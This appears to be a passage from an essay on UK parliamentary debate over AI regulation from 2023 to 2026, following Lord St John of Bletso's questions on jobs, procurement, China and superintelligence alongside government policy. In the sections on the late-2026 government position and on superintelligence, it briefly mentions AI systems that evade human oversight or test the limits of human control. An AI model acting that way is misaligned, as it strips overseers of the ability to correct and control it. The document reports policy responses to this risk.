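The reason to set up an AI authority by Act of Parliament is to make it more independent of the government. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, pointed out in June 2026 that a future government could shut down the AI Security Institute overnight. The institute, which tests advanced AI models, is a unit within a department. He had drafted a Private Member's Bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that decides which bills get priority. Lord Holmes's authority would have had more protection than the institute because a minister could not dissolve it without the consent of both Houses, although a government with a firm majority in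 the Commons can usually get that consent.

The cost objection mostly concerns the duties on firms. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, feared that red tape would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". Baroness Stowell had made a similar point in 2024, warning that extensive rules could entrench the firms already dominating the market. The objection is serious for a rule that every business using AI must appoint an officer, but it has little force against a body that only coordinates regulators, unless such a body tends to gain powers over time, as its opponents may reasonably suspect.

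Lord Clement-Jones cited a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. The figure doesn't show which powers people want or what they would give up for them.

The Bishop of Hereford thought regulating sector by sector was inadequate for another reason. The dangers experts warn about are not specific to any sector, he said, so governments should put guardrails in place while developers are building the systems. By the end of the year this had become the main argument in British AI policy.

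### The government's position in late 2026

In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to address systems that evade human oversight and the reporting of serious AI incidents. Days later the government tabled a new clause for that bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

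In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It listed ten gaps, including that the state had no statutory power to access models or halt their deployment, and that developers had no duty to report incidents. The AI Security Institute relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and was not a regulator.

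Lord Holmes's bill would have filled few of those gaps. It provided for outside audits and allowed for offences to be created later, but it did not require incident reporting or include a power to stop a release. He wrote it mainly to help people subject to AI decisions and artists whose work was used to train AI.

Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI. He called for an international agreement through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, and set up a Cabinet committee on AI. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the cyber security bill among his measures but no AI bill. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that international agreement is to come before any dedicated domestic law.

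On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a new law on frontier AI and compulsory independent testing before release. He worried that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, argued that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

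Reynolds supported the earlier policy for a new reason. In 2024 Lord Camrose argued that the risks were too poorly understood for a law, which is harder to argue now that the prime minister himself is warning about them.

The worry about access is more substantial, because American companies build most of the models Britain depends on and can choose where to offer them. But the institute's access is already voluntary, so a company could withdraw it even without a new law. Some evidence also suggests that firms will accept British rules. Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative and newspaper executive, said in the June debate that Google had just given publishers more control over their work after the competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business. He took this as proof that big technology companies won't leave because of proportionate regulation. The example is useful,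 but leaving the British search market would cost Google far more than holding back one new model.

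## Foreign rules, superintelligence and jobs: his contributions from 2024 to 2026

On 14 November 2023, eight days before Lord Holmes introduced his bill, the Lords discussed whose rules British AI companies would end up following. Two weeks earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the federal government. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, a single law with stricter rules for riskier uses. Lord Bassam of Brighton, a Labour peer, asked whether Britain planned anything like the American order.

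Viscount Camrose said the government had no such plans for now. He told the House that Britain was "very closely aligned to the US approach" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He wanted to understand the technology before legislating, and he cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun for the view that regulating AI now would be like regulating commercial air travel in 1925, though Parliament had passed an Air Navigation Act in 1920. His claim of alignment overstated the similarity, because the American order put a duty on developers, while Lord Camrose could cite only safety policies that companies had published at the Technology Secretary's request.

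Lord Browne of Ladyton warned that British firms would comply with American and European rules because they want to sell in those markets, leaving Britain with "external regulation and none of our own". Lord Camrose replied that he wanted British regulation to be "highly interoperable" with other countries' rules, and that data protection, equality and competition law already applied to AI.

Lord Browne was right about exporters. A British company that sells software for screening job applicants to employers in France will have to meet the EU's rules for high-risk systems, whatever Parliament decides. But someone applying for a job in Leeds benefits only if the company sells the same version at home, and she can't enforce the EU's rules in a British court. Britain could therefore end up in a worse position than Lord Browne described, with foreign rules for its exporters and no equivalent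 protection for its own people.

Lord St John did not speak in this exchange. His 2022 argument about exports and common standards is close to Lord Browne's concern, but it doesn't show whether he wanted British rules to match the EU's or America's.

Both foreign models have changed since then. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) sets out the European timetable. The EU's bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models that August, and most of the rest in August 2026. However, an amendment in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. This was partly because European standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that help companies show they comply. By October 2026 only one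 standard was ready. These delays lend some support to Lord St John's remark in 2022 that it is hard to apply standards to something that keeps evolving, and to Lord Camrose's worry about legislating early.

In the United States, President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it with a general law on AI. Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. One bipartisan draft would override state laws on AI for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the most Congress might pass before the November elections. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue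 Wave Means for AI Policy* that the elections won't end the patchwork of American rules but could lead to a federal standard and closer ties with Europe. The United States therefore currently has no single set of AI rules with which Britain could align.

### Funding and "regulatory pathways"

In a debate on science and the economy on 31 October 2024, Lord St John said that the technology sector in Britain and Europe was "massively underpowered and underfunded" compared with that of the United States. He asked where Europe's equivalents of Meta, Alphabet, Tesla, Apple and Microsoft were. In the full speech, available in Parallel Parliament's *Lord St John of Bletso debates* (2024), he blamed Britain's failure to turn good research into businesses, the cost of visas for skilled workers, and the loss of university spin-outs to foreign investors. He suggested a cross-departmental task force to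 simplify funding for growing technology firms, and concluded that the key was to make the sector more attractive to global capital.

He made one remark about regulation, saying, "We need to create specialised regulatory pathways for emerging technologies". He probably wanted an approval route better suited to new kinds of treatment and software, rather than separate rules for AI. In medicine, a regulatory pathway is usually the route by which a new product gets approval, and he had told the House that he would concentrate on the life sciences. He had also just praised AI's potential in medical imaging and diagnosis, and in the same sentence he went on to ask for incentives for preventive healthcare.

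An existing regulator can provide that. In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords that the medicines regulator was arranging a sandbox for AI used as a medical device. Lord St John's request fits this sort of scheme well and would need neither a new AI authority nor cross-sector rules.

### The question about China

In January 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, went to Beijing for economic talks with the Chinese government. When the Lords discussed the results on 14 January, Lord St John asked what bilateral agreements "are being discussed on the governance of AI". This is his most direct known question about international AI policy. Parallel Parliament's *UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue Debate* (2025) shows that Lord Livermore, the Treasury minister, called it a very good question, admitted he had no answer and promised to write.

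Lord Livermore's letter (Livermore, 2025) is dated 27 January 2024, evidently a slip for 2025. He named no agreement with China, signed or under discussion. Instead, he wrote about the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which had signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024. He also listed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries and the EU signed in November 2023; a coming summit in Paris; and a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights that Britain had signed alongside the United States and the EU. The Bletchley Declaration was the most relevant item on his list because China was one of the 28 countries, but he didn't mention that.

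Lord Livermore could have given a better answer. The two governments had agreed a document at the end of their talks on 11 January, three days before Lord St John asked his question. In paragraph 51 of that document, the UK government's *2025 UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue* (2025), they commit to "holding a channel of communication on AI" and welcome the work of international AI summits in addressing its risks. Lord Livermore did not mention this in the chamber or in his letter.

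The document creates no legal obligations and doesn't specify who would use the channel, how often, or what they would discuss. Its arrangements for finance are much more definite. They name the regulators on each side and include plans for an annual forum between them. So Lord Livermore could fairly have said that there was a promise to talk but no agreement on governing AI, which would have told Lord St John more than a page about other countries.

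Lord Livermore also wrote in the letter that the government was committed to making the institute a statutory body. The government had still not done so in June 2026, when Lord Tarassenko raised the matter.

### Cooperation, jobs and procurement in 2025

AI became a regular subject for Lord St John in his last year in the House. Westminster Brief's *Lord St John of Bletso* lists 13 sessions he took part in between June 2025 and March 2026. He raised AI in at least seven of them and asked about jobs in five of those.

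The first was on 5 June 2025, when Lord Holmes asked about progress on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which makes 50 recommendations for increasing the use of AI in Britain. He argued that the plan's breadth showed the need for cross-sector regulation. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, said that existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields, that the government wanted to build up an industry for checking AI products, and that it still intended to legislate for the most advanced systems.

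Lord St John spoke next and asked how the government was promoting "co-operation and collaboration between the public and private sectors". Lord Vallance replied that public research funding helps universities to create new companies, and that the AI Security Institute examines large companies' models during development to foresee problems (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The second part of this answer was about safety, but Lord St John had asked only about developing and using AI.

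Six days later he asked what assessment ministers had made of AI's effect on the job market and what they were doing to retrain workers. Lord Katz, another minister, pointed in reply to a forthcoming industrial strategy and record spending on training for young people (Parallel Parliament, *United Kingdom Jobs Market*, 2025). He cited no assessment and left out mid-career workers, who have more to lose if their occupation shrinks.

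On 13 November Lord St John tried again, asking about AI's "dual impact", meaning the jobs it would displace and those it would create. Baroness Sherlock, the work and pensions minister, said the question was "obsessing most government departments and most employers". She thought the biggest risk to the country was failing to adopt AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord St John of Bletso and Baroness Sherlock* (2025), she also quoted a World Economic Forum forecast that AI would create 170 million jobs worldwide over five years and displace 90 million.

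Those figures are less reassuring than they sound. The forum was estimating the combined effect of several large trends, including AI, ageing populations and the move to green energy. A worldwide total also doesn't show what will happen in Britain, and a surplus of new jobs is little help to a payroll clerk who isn't qualified for any of them. Baroness Sherlock acknowledged part of this when she said that the new jobs would be different and that Britain had to make sure it got the good ones.

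Later the same day, in a debate on the economy, Lord St John said the government spent £434 billion a year on goods and services, and that AI and automation "could—not shall but could" cut much of that cost by 10% to 20%. He suggested that even the lower figure might save £40 billion or more. He wanted ministers to look for such savings before raising taxes, because he favoured a smaller state.

The arithmetic is right, but he gave no source for the percentages in the speech (Parallel Parliament, *Economic and Taxation Policies*, 2025). Software can find duplicate orders and compare suppliers' prices, but it is much less obvious how it would cut the price of a hospital or a warship by a tenth. Lord Livermore, closing the debate, mentioned Lord St John's remarks on Budget speculation but did not respond to the idea about AI.

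### Superintelligent AI

On 26 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligent AI, meaning systems that would far surpass people at almost any intellectual task. He quoted the head of MI5 on autonomous systems that might evade human oversight, and urged ministers to start talking to other countries about safety controls.

Lord St John asked what "economic and labour market risks" came with superintelligent AI, "as distinct from generative AI", which produces text, images or software on request. In July 2023 he had described even general AI as theoretical. He evidently thought the economic effects of superintelligence were worth a minister's attention, though his question doesn't show that he now expected it to be developed.

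The distinction he drew is useful because policies designed for AI that does part of a person's job might fail with superintelligence. If an AI system does part of an accountant's work, the accountant can spend more time on the rest, or move to a job that people still do better than AI. A superintelligent system would leave far fewer such jobs, at least among those that depend on thinking.

Baroness Lloyd did not address this. She replied, according to Parallel Parliament, that people disagree about how AI will develop and how fast, and that the AI Security Institute had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over the previous 18 months. She said the institute was tracking abilities that "would test the limits of human control". Her reply answered Lord Hunt's concern better than Lord St John's, since a superintelligence under perfect human control could still put many people out of work.

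Ten days later Lord St John asked for an assessment of "the number and the type of jobs" that AI-driven automation would affect most. Lord Katz gave neither, but said that every adult could now take free courses in practical AI skills, that the government aimed to train about 10 million workers, and that it was setting up a unit on AI and the future of work (Parallel Parliament, *Jobs Market Debate*, 2026). The government had published an assessment of AI's effects on the labour market that January, as a minister told the Lords (Westminster Brief, *Employment*, 2026), but Lord Katz did not mention it.

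### The farewell speech

By the time he gave his farewell speech on 17 March 2026, Lord St John had asked ministers about AI and jobs four times in eight months without getting an estimate for Britain. In the speech he raised the subject again, along with procurement. He asked what ministers were doing to use AI to find savings and reduce duplication in public purchasing, which he now put at "in excess of £300 billion a year", well below his November figure. He did not explain the difference. He said even small inefficiencies might cost tens of billions, but this time gave no other estimate of what AI could save.

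He then spoke about what he called the other side of the AI revolution. He still expected AI to raise productivity and growth, but said it would displace people, particularly in administrative, professional and middle-income work. He told the House, "I cannot assume that the labour market will adjust itself organically", and added, "We need to act deliberately." He asked for large-scale retraining, incentives for businesses to retrain their staff, and closer partnerships between industry, government and education. Without these measures, he feared a "two-speed economy" in which opportunities grew for some people and shrank for many others.

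He had been calmer in July 2023, when he told the Lords it was "generally accepted" that AI's long-term effect on British employment would be "broadly neutral". Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate* (2023) also includes this passage. In 2018, he had also expected new jobs to replace those that AI destroyed.

The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Employment can recover in the long run after a miserable decade for the people who lose their jobs, and in 2023 he was reporting a general opinion as much as making a forecast. He had already called for more training, at least in small and medium-sized firms. But by 2026 he had lost confidence that the market would adjust without much help. He didn't say what had changed his mind, though he remarked that nobody on the 2017 committee had foreseen how far AI would affect people's lives.

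Retraining is a sensible response if AI displaces some occupations and leaves others short of workers. But it depends on knowing which occupations those are, which is why his unanswered question in February mattered. Retraining would help much less if AI came to outperform people in most office work, the possibility behind his question in January. He did not return to superintelligence in the farewell speech.

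When Lord St John called for deliberate action, he was asking for labour policy. Nothing he proposed would restrict what AI companies may build or how employers may use their products. He did not suggest regulating the effect on jobs, for instance by requiring large employers to consult their staff before replacing them with software. His last speech does not mention AI regulation.

Lord Livermore was well prepared this time because the Chancellor had lectured on AI and the economy that lunchtime. He agreed about using procurement wisely and referred to reforms announced that day, but didn't say how they would use AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On jobs, he said the government would establish an AI economics institute to develop policies "exactly along the lines" that Lord St John had described. In July, more than three months after Lord St John's departure, a minister told the Lords that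 the new institute would deepen the government's analysis. She also listed £187 million for digital skills and a £20 million scheme to redesign entry-level jobs in technology.
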